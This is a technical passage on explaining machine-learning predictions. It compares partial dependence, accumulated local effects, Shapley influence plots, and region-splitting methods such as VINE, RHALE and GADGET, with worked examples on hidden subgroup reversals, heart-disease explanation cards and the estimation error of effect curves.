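Feature s is +1 for some rows and −1 for the others, and feature x has a mean of zero. The two are independent, so no plot has to use combinations of values that fall outside the data. For example, x could be a dose that raises the predicted outcome in one group of patients and lowers it in the other.

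PD and ALE both have a slope equal to the average of s. The individual curve of a row has a slope of s. For the influence of x, the expected prediction is zero when nothing is known or when only s is known, (average of s) × x when only x is known, and s × x when both are known. The Shapley formula for two features then gives

φ = ½ (average of s) x + ½ s x

| Group | PD and ALE slope | Individual curves | Influences |
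|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, s = +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Equal groups, s = −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 95% majority, s = +1 | 0.9 | +1 | +0.95 |
| 5% minority, s = −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.05 |

Influence plots are most useful when the groups are equal. The PD and ALE curves are then flat, as if the model ignored x, but the influence plot shows a cross, which makes it clear that the model uses x. However, the arms of the cross are only half as steep as the real effects.

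With a 5% minority, the influence plot is misleading. Raising x by one lowers each of the minority's predictions by one, but their dots lie along an almost flat line, so an owner who coloured them by s would conclude that x hardly affects this group. The slope of a reversed group's influences is minus its share of the rows, so smaller groups have flatter lines.

The cause is the equal-share rule, which gives x its average effect plus half of its interaction with s. In the minority, the average effect is 0.9x and the interaction is −1.9x. Half of the interaction, −0.95x, nearly cancels the average effect, and the other half goes to s. For a minority row with x = 2, the prediction is 2 below average, and the Shapley values attribute 0.1 of that to x and 1.9 to s. The dots in the plot for s are therefore widely spread at s = −1, which is a warning, but they don't show that the effect of x is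 reversed.

An owner who already suspects which group is affected can draw the background sample from that group alone. The average of s is then −1, so the influences of x have the correct slope of −1.

More data would not help here, since the calculation uses exact values. *Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that common attribution methods, including Shapley values, can fail even when the features are independent and the estimates are perfect.

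One remedy is to report the two halves of the formula separately. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls them the standalone effect, which is the feature's centred PD value, and the in-context effect, which is the average change in the row's prediction when other values replace the feature's own. The method labels a feature "reversed" for a row when both effects are large enough to matter and have opposite signs. In the minority row with x = 2, the standalone effect is 1.8 and the in-context effect is −2, so x gets this label even though its Shapley value is close to zero. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. However, the "reversed" label requires an average effect to compare with. With equal groups, the standalone effect is zero, so the method would label x "amplified" in both.

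The individual curves show the slope of −1 directly if the plot includes some from the minority. Plots of large datasets often show only a sample of the curves. A random sample of 100 would include about five from a group that makes up 5% of the rows, but if the group made up 1%, 37% of such samples would include none. Even when the minority's curves are in the plot, the owner still has to find out what their rows have in common.

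### Clustering the individual curves

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, automates that search. For each feature, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Cluster the individual curves by their slopes, so that curves of similar shape end up together even if their heights differ.
2. For each cluster, train a decision tree with a single split to tell its rows from all the others. The split becomes the cluster's label, such as "not a working day".
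3. Merge clusters whose labels use the same feature and direction, with thresholds no further apart than 5% of the feature's range.

VINE then draws the average curve of each cluster over the PD curve. Because it groups curves by shape, it should separate the two slopes in the two-group example, even for the 5% minority, and label them by s.

Britton tested VINE on boosted tree models for three datasets. Between 60% and 66% of the labels used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, according to a standard measure. Random labels would have done so 23% to 30% of the time. Britton also tried to reconstruct the models' predictions by adding up values read from the curves, and the VINE curves gave better reconstructions than the PD curves on all three datasets. The clusters thus contain information that PD leaves out, but the labels are not always reliable.

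Like individual curves, VINE also evaluates the model on feature combinations that fall outside the data. In a model of bike rentals, it showed unusually low predictions for spring rows with a month between July and December, an impossible combination. Britton suggests either rejecting such records on entry or dropping one of the two features.

A label with only one split can't describe a group such as women over 60, which requires a split on sex and another on age. Herbinger and colleagues warn that clustering the curves first and describing the clusters afterwards can produce misleading interpretations. Instead, they search from the start for groups that are easy to describe.

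### Measuring the spread around ALE

ALE has no individual curves, but it does calculate a change for every row within its bin. RHALE (robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE), which Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, introduced, shows how much those changes differ. With μ(z) for the average slope among rows with value z, the spread σ(z) is the standard deviation of their slopes:

σ(z)² = E[(f′(z, C) − μ(z))² | plotted feature = z]

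Without interactions, the spread is zero. RHALE draws the spread as a band around the ALE curve. Under the curve, each bin has a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the slopes most rows have. (RHALE also chooses the width of its bins automatically.)

In one example, a feature has a slope of +5 in half of the rows and −5 in the other half. The ALE curve is flat, but the band around it is wide and the violin plots bulge at +5 and −5.

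The band is less useful for small groups. In the example with a 5% minority, the slopes have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 0.46 to 1.34. This suggests that the effect varies in strength but is always positive. The band would include zero only if the reversed group made up at least about 15% of the rows. The violin plot is better here because it would show a small bulge at −1.

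RHALE can avoid some false alarms from individual curves. In an example from Gkolemis and colleagues, x3 is almost a copy of x1, and the model's response to x1 depends on whether x3 is negative. Five-sixths of the individual curves for x1 have a deep wave over its positive values and the rest are straight lines, which looks like two groups of rows. *Global Effect*, a tutorial for Effector, a Python package that draws these plots, attributes the difference to regions with hardly any data. The wave appears only when a row keeps its negative x3 while its x1 is changed to a positive value. RHALE leaves such rows out and shows a flat curve over positive x1, with some spread from another interaction.

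Correlation narrows the RHALE band, just as it narrows the band of dots in an influence plot. In the running example, the slopes of the individual curves for x2 have a standard deviation of 0.2 across all rows, but only 0.09 among rows with the same x2. The RHALE band is therefore less than half as wide as a band computed from all the individual curves.

### Splitting the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET (generalised additive decomposition of global effects), which divides the data into regions where the rows respond similarly and draws separate plots for each region. The method works with PD, ALE and influence plots, which differ only in what counts as a row's own effect, h(v, cᵢ). For PD, this is the individual curve, centred on its own mean; for ALE, it is the slope or change within the bin; and for influence plots, it is the Shapley value.

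The splitting works like a decision tree:

1. Choose which features to plot and which features may define the regions.
2. At each value v of a plotted feature, add up the squared distances between the rows' effects and their average: L(v) = Σᵢ [h(v, cᵢ) − average of h at v]².
3. Add up L(v) over all values v to get the total disagreement for that feature.
4. Try every possible split, such as "age up to 32" against "age over 32". Recalculate the disagreement on each side, using that side's own average, and add up the results for both sides and all plotted features.
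5. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement.
6. Repeat within each region until further splits improve little, the tree reaches a set depth, or a region would have too few rows.

In the two-group example, splitting on s removes all the disagreement, and the two PD curves have the correct slopes of +1 and −1. Herbinger and colleagues tried a similar case with a neural network trained on 500 rows. The outcome rose by 3 per unit of x1 where x3 was positive and fell by 3 elsewhere, so the PD curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data at x3 ≈ 0, which removed 98% of the disagreement for x1.

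Influence plots for each region should use Shapley values recalculated with background rows from that region. Recalculating takes more computation, but it matters when several features interact at once. In 30 runs with an XGBoost model, GADGET made the necessary second round of splits in about 90% of runs with recalculated values and in 10% without.

The choice of plot matters more when features are correlated. When Herbinger and colleagues raised the correlation between x1 and x3 to 0.9 and trained 30 neural networks, GADGET chose the correct feature for its first split in 100% of runs with ALE, 97% with influences and 70% with PD. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) still uses PD to find regions, on the grounds that even biased curves will disagree where there is a real interaction. This is a reasonable case for using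 PD as a first screen, but the curves can also disagree where real rows show no difference, so a region found by PD is worth checking with ALE when features are correlated.

### Weekdays, weekends and a risk score

Effector is a Python package that finds regions for one plotted feature at a time, whereas GADGET can find a single set of regions for several features. Effector weights the disagreement in each region by the region's share of the rows and recommends at most three levels of splits, which gives up to eight regions. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) applies the package to a model of hourly bike rentals. The overall PD curve for hour of day has sharp peaks at about 7:30 and 17:00, when people commute. Effector split the data into weekdays and weekends. The weekday curve has the same two peaks, but the weekend curve has a single peak between 13:00 and 16:00. Someone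 who relied on the overall curve would wrongly expect the model to predict a rush hour at weekends.

Herbinger and colleagues used ALE and found the same groups in a random forest. A single split on working day removed 88% of the disagreement for hour and working day together. When they also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days again, which reduced the disagreement for hour by a further 15%. Temperature's effects had shown little sign of an interaction, so a feature can be worth considering for splits even if its own plot looks uniform.

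VINE also found the weekend pattern, but this is an easy case because weekends make up two days in seven and one recorded feature identifies them.

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce whether the score rated each of 3,373 defendants as high or low risk. On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET split the data by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the disagreement. The racial gap was larger among defendants over 32 with more prior crimes and among younger defendants with fewer. A model owner who saw only the overall plot could have dismissed the gap as small. These results describe the trained model, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how COMPAS itself works.

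### What these methods miss

The main weakness of splitting is that it can miss small groups. Herbinger and colleagues required at least 40 rows per region in several experiments, and at least 100 in a larger one. In a dataset of 500 rows, a 5% minority has only 25 rows, too few to form a region of its own under either minimum.

A stronger interaction can also hide a small group. Suppose the model is f = (s + 0.9t) × x, where s = −1 for 5% of rows as before, and t is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the other features. The effect of x is positive for the whole majority and negative for the whole minority. If x is the only plotted feature, GADGET splits on t first, which removes 81% of the disagreement. Splitting either half on s would remove another 9.5% of the original disagreement. In one simulation, Herbinger and colleagues require each new split to achieve at least a fifth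 of the previous improvement, which here is 16.2%. Under that rule, GADGET would stop after splitting on t, leaving two PD curves with slopes of 1.8 and 0, neither of which shows the reversed minority. Effector compares each improvement with the disagreement left by the previous level, so it would also split on s.

Comparing explanation methods within a region can reveal such leftover differences. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) searches for regions where different methods agree, because interactions and dependence between features make them differ. In the region with a PD slope of 0, the per-point influences would still form two lines with different slopes, which shows that the region is not uniform.

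Splitting also selects for the largest reduction in disagreement among the individual curves, so it can miss a small group whose effect goes in the wrong direction. In the running example, the effect of x2 is negative only for the 0.6% of rows with x1 below 5. A split at x1 = 5 would isolate those rows but remove only 5% of the disagreement, compared with 64% for a split at x1 = 10. An owner who knows which direction to expect can count the individual curves that go the other way and look up their rows, whatever the size of the group. Tree models have jagged curves, so the count should ignore very small reversals.

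When many features interact, splitting the data into a few regions may leave much of the disagreement between individual curves. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to detect spam from 57 features. They first dropped the features whose individual curves differed little, which left 30. They then shuffled the outcomes, retrained the model and kept the features whose disagreement was larger than chance would explain, which left 12. GADGET divided the data into five regions, but a third of the disagreement remained. More regions would reduce it further but would add more plots to read. Dropping features with little disagreement can also hide a rare reversal, because an effect reversed in 1% of rows produces only 4% as much disagreement as one reversed in half of them.

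None of these plots can show a group defined by a variable that the model doesn't use and its other features don't capture. Suppose the outcome is s × x, where s is 1 for 95% of rows and −1 for the rest, but nobody recorded s. A model trained on x alone will learn roughly 0.9x. Every individual curve then has the same slope of 0.9, so there are no differences between curves to reveal the group. The plots describe the model correctly, but the model predicts 0.9x for the minority when the outcome is −x. To find that fault, the owner has to compare predictions with outcomes. About 5% of the rows will have errors of roughly 1.9 times the size of x.

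## Whether an influence plot shows how the prediction would change

The height of a dot in an influence plot is a share of the gap between one row's prediction and the average. That definition doesn't involve changing the feature, so a rise in the dots from left to right doesn't by itself show that raising the feature would raise the prediction. It is a natural conclusion to draw, though, and software documentation encourages it. Snowflake's instructions for drawing the plot, *Influence sensitivity plots*, say it can help users understand "how changes in feature values influence model predictions". DataRobot's *SHAP reference* says that SHAP values give the direction of a feature's relationship, positive or negative.

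### Three readings of a heart-disease plot

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues examine what a doctor might conclude from such a plot. They trained 100 boosted trees, each up to three splits deep, on a public dataset to predict whether a patient has heart disease. For one patient aged 43, the influence of age is −0.22. Across the whole dataset, influence rises with age and is about zero for a patient of 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

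- Stability: similar patients of a similar age have a similar influence for age.
- Extrapolation: this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because the influence for a 53-year-old is higher.
- Monotonicity: predicted risk rises with age, because influence does.

The plot is a fair check on how stable the influences are. Most patients aged about 43 have influences between −0.3 and −0.1. But when Günther and colleagues used a random forest of unlimited depth and plotted one patient with the 50 most similar patients, some of almost the same age had influences on opposite sides of zero. A doctor could learn very little about the next patient from a single influence value in that model.

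Extrapolation and monotonicity can fail even when the dots look orderly. For one patient in the boosted model, the influences of the 50 nearest neighbours rise with age. Günther and colleagues then changed only this patient's age, left the rest of the record alone and ran the model again. The predicted risk fell as age increased. An owner who expected risk to rise with age would have found the plot reassuring, although the model did the opposite for this patient. (They chose the patient as a counterexample and don't report how often this happens.)

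### Why the other influences matter

A prediction is the average prediction plus the influences of all the features. The plot for age shows only age's influence, but changing age can change the others too, because each includes a share of its feature's interactions with age.

In their example, Günther and colleagues suggest exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion) as a possible cause. Among the neighbours with this symptom, its influence ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, so the influence must depend on something else in the record. Age is a plausible cause, but they don't establish this.

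The running example allows an exact account. The following is a calculation made here, not a published result. The influence of x2 was derived earlier as 0.05 x1 (x2 − 50) + 0.45, and the same method gives the influence of x1:

φ₁ = 3.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.05 x1 x2 − 34.55

Take a row with x1 = 4, for which x2 is typically about 63, and raise x2 from 60 to 65.

| | x2 = 60 | x2 = 65 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
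| Influence of x2 | 2.45 | 3.45 | +1.0 |
| Influence of x1 | −38.55 | −40.05 | −1.5 |
| Prediction | 198.0 | 197.5 | −0.5 |

For each one-unit increase in x2, its influence rises by 0.2 but the prediction falls by 0.1. The difference comes from x1, whose influence falls by 0.3 although x1 hasn't changed. Because the model multiplies the two features, a low x1 lowers the row's prediction more when x2 is high.

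In any model with two features, the slope of a row's influence is the average of the partial dependence (PD) slope and the slope of the row's own curve. Here the PD slope is 0.5 and the row's own slope is −0.1, so the influence has a slope of 0.2. The influence's slope has the wrong sign whenever the row's own slope is opposite in sign to the PD slope but less steep. This follows from the equal-share rule, which also flattened the influences of the reversed minority in the two-group example.

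In the running example, the slope of the influence plot has the wrong sign only for rows with x1 below 5, about 0.6% of the total, but it has the wrong size much more often. At x1 = 6, the influence rises by 0.3 per unit of x2, while the prediction rises by only 0.1. At x1 = 14, the influence rises by 0.7 and the prediction by 0.9. The two rates are equal only at the average x1.

### Reading the height of a single dot

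A cruder reading, which is wrong far more often, takes the sign of a single dot's influence as the direction the prediction would move if the feature were raised. In the running example, x2 has a negative influence in about 43% of rows, mostly because their x2 is below average, but raising x2 would raise the prediction in almost all of those rows.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat guessing about whether the prediction rises or falls as a feature changes near a row. The result covers SHAP and any other method whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and treat the features of an additive model separately. The proof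 constructs two models that give the row the same attribution but behave in opposite ways around it. This is possible because the attribution also depends on predictions far from the row, which can be adjusted to keep the attribution the same.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested trained models. On each of five tabular datasets, they trained ten small neural networks and took 20 test rows. For each numerical feature, they checked whether raising its value by up to a tenth of its range gave a higher average prediction than lowering it by the same amount. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments, which also included image data and a test for features that the model ignores. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour close to the row did much better on some, but not all, of the tabular tasks.

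This is strong evidence against reading the sign of a dot, but it bears less on the trend across dots, which Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test. In one of their examples, the model has a single feature and predicts axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. But a model with one feature has no interactions, so an influence plot would trace its curve exactly, and a reader who followed the dots would get the slope right.

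### When the trend can be trusted

If the model is additive, each feature's influence depends only on that feature's value. Changing age then doesn't change the other influences, so the rise in the dots equals the rise in the prediction. Günther and colleagues confirmed this on the heart data with 300 trees of one split each, which can't represent interactions. The dots lay on a single curve, and the change in the patient's prediction followed that curve.

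The dots also give the true effect of a feature that has no interactions, even if the rest of the model isn't additive. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* proves this for boosted trees.

The paper illustrates this with 82,017 simulated claims for workplace injuries. One model allowed interactions between all features except the date and the worker's sex. The dots for those two features followed the PD curves exactly, while the dots for the other features scattered. In a fully additive model of the same claims, being female raised the logarithm of the expected cost by 0.32 with everything else fixed, which raised the expected cost by about 38%. XGBoost has a setting that forbids chosen interactions, so an owner who cares about the direction of one feature's effect can make that feature's plot reliable, though the model may become less accurate.

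For other models, Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version. Take a region of similar rows and a model with d features. For each feature, calculate the variance of its influence among rows that have the same value of that feature, and average this over the region. If the result is at most ε for every feature, some additive model g fits the original model f in that region with

average of (f − g)² ≤ d² ε

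Each component of g gives the mean influence of one feature at each of its values, which is the line through the middle of the dots on that feature's plot. The difference f − g is a sum of d leftovers, one per feature, and the square of each leftover averages at most ε. Squaring the sum gives d² products, each averaging at most ε, so (f − g)² averages at most d²ε.

The typical error of the additive model is at most d times the typical scatter of the dots. With ten features and a scatter of 0.1 in each plot, the bound allows an error of 1, so low scatter is a weaker guarantee when the model has many features. The condition on scatter applies to all d plots, including those the owner isn't looking at.

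Günther and colleagues conclude that the extrapolation and monotonicity readings are approximately valid in such a region. This doesn't follow when features are correlated, as another calculation made here on the running example shows. If the region is the whole population, ε is 0.0475 for both features, so the bound on the mean squared error is 4 × 0.0475 = 0.19. The actual error is 0.036 and the variance of the predictions is 98, so by this measure the model is almost perfectly additive.

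But the additive model's component for x2, the bent curve found earlier, rises by 10 between x2 = 40 and x2 = 60, while the prediction for a row with x1 = 13.6 rises by 17.2. The theorem doesn't account for this error because it averages over rows in the data, where rows with x1 = 13.6 and x2 = 60 almost never occur. Reading the plot as the change in prediction is safer if the features are nearly independent within the region, so that changing one still gives a row like the others.

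### A band of actual changes

The explanation card for SHAP includes a more direct check, which does run the model on the changed rows:

1. Find the 50 rows most similar to the one of interest. The ranges of their feature values define the region.
2. Plot the influences of these rows and fit a line through them.
3. For each row, vary the plotted feature across the region's range with the other features fixed, which gives the row's individual curve.
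4. Shift each curve up or down so that it passes through the row's own dot.
5. At each value of the feature, mark the highest and lowest of the shifted curves with dotted lines.

In symbols, the shifted curve of row i is

f(v, cᵢ) − f(row i) + φ(row i)

The dots show fairly accurately how the prediction changes if the two dotted lines are close together, but can't be read that way if the lines are far apart. For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the band between the lines was very wide. For another patient it was narrow, and the doctor can read on the card that the fitted line roughly reflects how age affects the prediction.

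In the running example, the band reveals the error that the theorem does not. The table shows the check for three typical rows, again calculated for this report.

| Row | Its own dot | Shifted curve at x2 = 40 | At x2 = 50 | At x2 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 13.6, x2 = 40 | −6.35 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 10.85 |
| x1 = 10, x2 = 50 | 0.45 | −4.55 | 0.45 | 5.45 |
| x1 = 6.4, x2 = 60 | 3.65 | 0.85 | 2.25 | 3.65 |
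| Band | | −6.35 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 2.25 | 3.65 to 10.85 |

The band is 7.2 wide at both ends, although the dots there typically scatter by only 0.44. Even a wide band can show whether the prediction rises or falls. The lower line at x2 = 60 is above the upper line at x2 = 40, so the prediction must be higher at 60 than at 40 for every row used to build the band. If the band's ranges at two x2 values overlap, the prediction may change in the opposite direction for some rows.

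The dotted lines mark extremes, so a single unusual row among the 50 can widen the band. This helps catch a rare reversal, but the lines don't show which row caused it. The region can also be broad. One of the published cards covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Rows outside the region go unchecked, so the owner would need many cards to cover a dataset.

Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the dotted lines come from shifted individual curves, which the band hides. An owner who has computed those curves can draw them all instead of the band and see which way the prediction would change for each row. The band is tidier for a doctor considering one patient, but Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether the band prevents misreadings.

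### What the influences rule out

An earlier result explains why the card must add something to the influences. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation of one row allows any firm conclusion about the model's predictions for other rows. Suppose the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. Learning the prediction for one row rules out every tree that predicts something else there, and learning the row's Shapley values rules out more. They call the explanation informative if, for a random sample of other rows, it has some chance of ruling out a set of predictions that the first prediction alone allowed.

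For trees of unlimited depth, Shapley values are not informative even in this weak sense. A row's Shapley values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the row. A deep tree can put a tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs around each row in the sample, and predict any value there without changing the Shapley values. If the depth is limited, the tree has too few leaves to do this, and Shapley values become informative.

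Adding more dots doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that the result holds for any finite number of explanations, which includes a complete influence plot. It holds even for additive models built from deep trees. The dots for these models lie exactly on the model's curves, but the curves can jump anywhere between two dots.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it first appears, because it assumes continuous features, for which a new row almost never repeats a value already on the plot. Values of sex, or of age in whole years, repeat often, and in an additive model the dots do give the effect at those values. The same paper finds that Shapley values are informative for models that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, provided the data cover the whole grid. If two features are always equal in the data, Shapley values can become uninformative again, because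 predictions for unequal pairs can be adjusted to make them take any values.

The standard of proof is also strict, because a conclusion counts only if no model in the class contradicts it, however unlikely training is to produce such a model. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still serve as a heuristic for debugging. This use is reasonable when an owner investigates a suspicious plot, since checking a false lead takes only a few extra predictions. Relying on a reassuring plot is poorly justified, because an owner who stops looking may leave a fault in place.

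Extra information can make the influences informative, and the explanation-cards paper proves this for a guarantee of stability. Suppose a model's predictions lie between 0 and 1, one patient's prediction is 0.7, and the provider guarantees that the influences of similar patients differ from this patient's by at most 0.2 in total. Then every similar patient's prediction must be between 0.5 and 0.9. But the provider can give such a guarantee only after examining the model in some other way.

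### Dividing up a prediction

Defenders of Shapley values can reply to this criticism that the values were never meant to show how a prediction would change. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* says that they "are not counterfactuals", so they can't support a statement such as "if I earned €300 more a year, my credit score would go up by five points". *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) likewise distinguishes attribution, which explains why one prediction differs from a baseline, from estimating the effect of a change. TruEra's article *Influence Sensitivity Plots Explained* defines the values in the company's plots as shares of the difference between the model's output for a row and its output for a comparison group.

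A small example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* supports the defence. The model is f = x1 x2 and the row to explain is (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), each feature gets half of the prediction. Compared with (1, 0), x1 gets nothing and x2 gets everything, at least under integrated gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along the path from the reference to the row. Both answers are correct. In the second, x1 has the same value in the reference and the row, so it can't explain the difference between their predictions. Yet raising x1 by one unit from the row would raise the prediction by 1, whichever reference the analyst chose.

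The defence holds for the influence values, which do break down a single prediction as intended, but it is weaker for the plot. An effect in the wrong direction, a reversal over part of the range and a reversed subgroup are all faults in how the prediction responds when an input changes. If influences aren't meant to show this, an owner can't use them alone to rule out those faults. The plot also puts the feature's value on the horizontal axis, which encourages readers to treat it as a forecast of how the prediction would change, and the vendors' instructions do little to discourage this.

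*Shapley Values* recommends showing individual curves alongside the values. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This takes many predictions when many features vary together. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 predictions to succeed more than 90% of the time. For one feature in one row, an individual curve with 20 values needs 20 predictions. Drawing this curve through the row's dot shows both the share of the prediction that the feature received and how the prediction would change if the feature changed.

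## How much of a curve is noise

Partial dependence (PD), accumulated local effects (ALE) and Shapley values all average over rows, so a different set of rows would give somewhat different results. An unexpected bump in their plots may therefore come from a fault in the model or from the choice of rows. An individual curve has no sampling error, because every point on it is a single prediction.

### Four sources of error

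Heiß and colleagues measure the error of a PD or ALE curve against the true effect, meaning the curve the same method would give if it used the real relation between features and outcome instead of the model. At any value of the feature,

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

| Part | Cause | Does it misdescribe this model? |
|---|---|---|
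| Model bias | The learning method gets the relation wrong on average, however often someone retrains it | No |
| Model variance | Another training sample would have produced a different model | No |
| Estimation bias | The calculation consistently misses the model's own curve | Yes |
| Estimation variance | Other rows would have given a different curve for the same model | Yes |

All four parts matter to someone who wants to learn about the world, but an owner looking for faults in a model should count only the two estimation parts as errors in the plot. Suppose a model has overfitted, meaning it has learned chance patterns in its training data, and its predicted risk dips at age 60 for no real reason. The dip is an error in the model, so an accurate plot should show it, and smoothing it away would hide a fault.

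The owner can tell the two cases apart by redrawing the curve from different rows without retraining the model. A bump that disappears was probably estimation noise. If the bump stays, the owner can retrain the model on resampled data to see whether the learning method usually produces it. A bump that appears in only one model out of ten probably comes from overfitting, but it still affects predictions if that model is the one in use.

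### Why ALE needs more rows

PD at a given value is an average of n predictions. Its variance is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the predictions across rows, so four times as many rows halve the standard error (the typical distance from the result with unlimited rows). The error in the curve's shape depends only on the spread of the centred individual curves, which comes from interactions. In the running example, the slopes for x2 have a standard deviation of 0.2 across rows. PD rises by 5 between x2 = 50 and x2 = 60, with a standard error of 0.2 for 100 rows and 0.02 for 10,000.

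ALE divides the same n rows among K bins, so each step of the curve averages only about n/K of them. The variance of a step is therefore about s²K/n, where s² is now the variance of the changes in prediction within the bin. The curve is a running sum of these steps, so an error in one step shifts all later points relative to the earlier ones. As with PD, a feature without interactions has no such noise.

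The factor K matters most for tree models, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose the prediction jumps by J at some value for half of the rows and doesn't change for the other half, so both curves should jump by 0.5J. With 1,000 rows, PD estimates this jump with a standard error of about 0.016J. ALE with 100 bins estimates it from only ten rows, so its standard error is about 0.16J. In a smooth model, narrower bins also make each row's change smaller, which offsets most of the precision lost by having fewer rows per bin.

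Heiß and colleagues checked the rates by applying both methods directly to known formulas, using 50 sample sizes from ten to a million rows. For a feature with interactions, the PD error fell roughly as 1/n, while the ALE error was closer to K/n in small samples and moved towards 1/n in large ones. For a feature without interactions, the ALE error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as bins. With fewer rows than bins, some bins must be empty, so the curve's step across them can't be estimated.

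### A simulation with known curves

The main experiment adds trained models. It uses three formulas: one with two features correlated at 0.9, a standard test function with independent features, and a physics formula for interfering waves. Each dataset also contains two features that have no effect. The outcomes include noise whose standard deviation is one-fifth that of the outcome.

The two learners are XGBoost and a generalised additive model, which here adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. Heiß and colleagues carefully tuned one version of each learner and chose settings that made another version overfit. They ran every combination 30 times with 1,250 rows and 30 times with 10,000.

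They drew each curve three ways: from the training rows, from a held-out fifth of the data after training on the rest, and by five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, each on four-fifths of the data, draws each model's curve from the remaining fifth and averages the five curves.

The table gives the variance of the x1 curves in the standard test function, for XGBoost with 1,250 rows. The percentage is the share of that variance due to estimation, and the rest comes from differences between the fitted models.

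| Curve | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, tuned model | 0.022 (4%) | 0.028 (14%) | 0.019 (4%) |
| PD, overfitted model | 0.086 (3%) | 0.112 (13%) | 0.046 (6%) |
| ALE, tuned model | 0.034 (32%) | 0.094 (79%) | 0.030 (51%) |
| ALE, overfitted model | 1.025 (58%) | 4.660 (67%) | 0.657 (87%) |

In the PD curves drawn from training rows, at least 96% of the variation comes from the models, so an odd shape in such a curve is probably something the model does. In the ALE curves drawn from held-out rows, most of the variation is noise. For the overfitted model, the typical deviation in these ALE curves is about 2.2, while the true curve spans only about 7. These shares are averages along the curve, so they don't give the probability that a particular bump is noise. The ALE figures are also rough, and for some features the estimated noise exceeded the total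 variance.

The overfitted additive model had a much smoother ALE curve than XGBoost, with a variance of 0.39 on held-out rows against 4.66. For PD, the additive model had the higher variance, 0.19 against 0.11. This fits the calculation about jumps, although the two learners also differ in other ways.

With correlated features, most of the PD error was bias. For the tuned XGBoost model and 1,250 rows, PD for x1 had a mean squared error of 0.28 on training rows, with only 0.01 from variance. With 10,000 rows the bias was still 0.41, compared with about 0.05 for ALE. PD relies on feature combinations that lie outside the data, and more rows of the same kind don't supply them. A narrow confidence band around such a curve would still be wrong about the world, though it might describe the model well.

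### Training rows, held-out rows or cross-validation

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute the curves on training or held-out rows. Some prefer training rows because there are more of them, and others avoid them because the model may have overfitted to them. In theory, PD has no estimation bias on held-out rows but may have some on training rows.

In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, using training rows added negligible bias, even for overfitted models, and the number of rows mattered more. For the tuned XGBoost model with correlated features, the mean squared error of ALE for x1 was 0.016 on 1,250 training rows and 0.047 on 250 held-out rows. The 100 grid points left about 2.5 held-out rows per bin, so about 8% of the bins would be empty if rows fell into them at random.

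They conclude that training rows are usually safe to use and often preferable. Their experiments cover only two kinds of learner and a handful of features, so this is less certain for a model with hundreds of features. Neither PD nor ALE uses the outcomes, so an owner can also avoid the choice by using new rows whose outcomes aren't known. These work just as well, and are better if they come from the population the model is now used on.

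Cross-validation helped overfitted models most. It roughly halved the variance of PD in the table, since averaging five models cancels some of the errors specific to each. But for the overfitted XGBoost model with correlated features, ALE for x1 varied less on training rows (0.10) than under cross-validation (0.15).

That cancelling is a drawback for finding faults, because the curve describes the average of five models, none of which is the one in use. If only the deployed model has a dip at age 60, the cross-validated curve won't show it. An owner can draw the five curves separately, with the deployed model's curve on top, and look for any shape that appears only in the deployed model's curve.

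Averaging makes more sense when the model is only a means of studying the data. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* averages held-out ALE curves from five random forests. It restricts the summary to features that improved the predictions on average and in at least four of the five folds.

### Choosing the bins

ALE hides detail and moves rows further from their actual values when it uses few bins, but with many bins each step depends on only a handful of rows. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate both problems with 60 rows and a curve that is wavy on the left and flat on the right. Five equal bins are too coarse to show the wave, and 50 make the whole estimated curve noisy.

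Their method, RHALE, lets the width vary. It relies on the fact that the variance of the slopes measured in a bin has two parts:

measured variance = variance between rows with the same feature value + variance of the average slope along the bin

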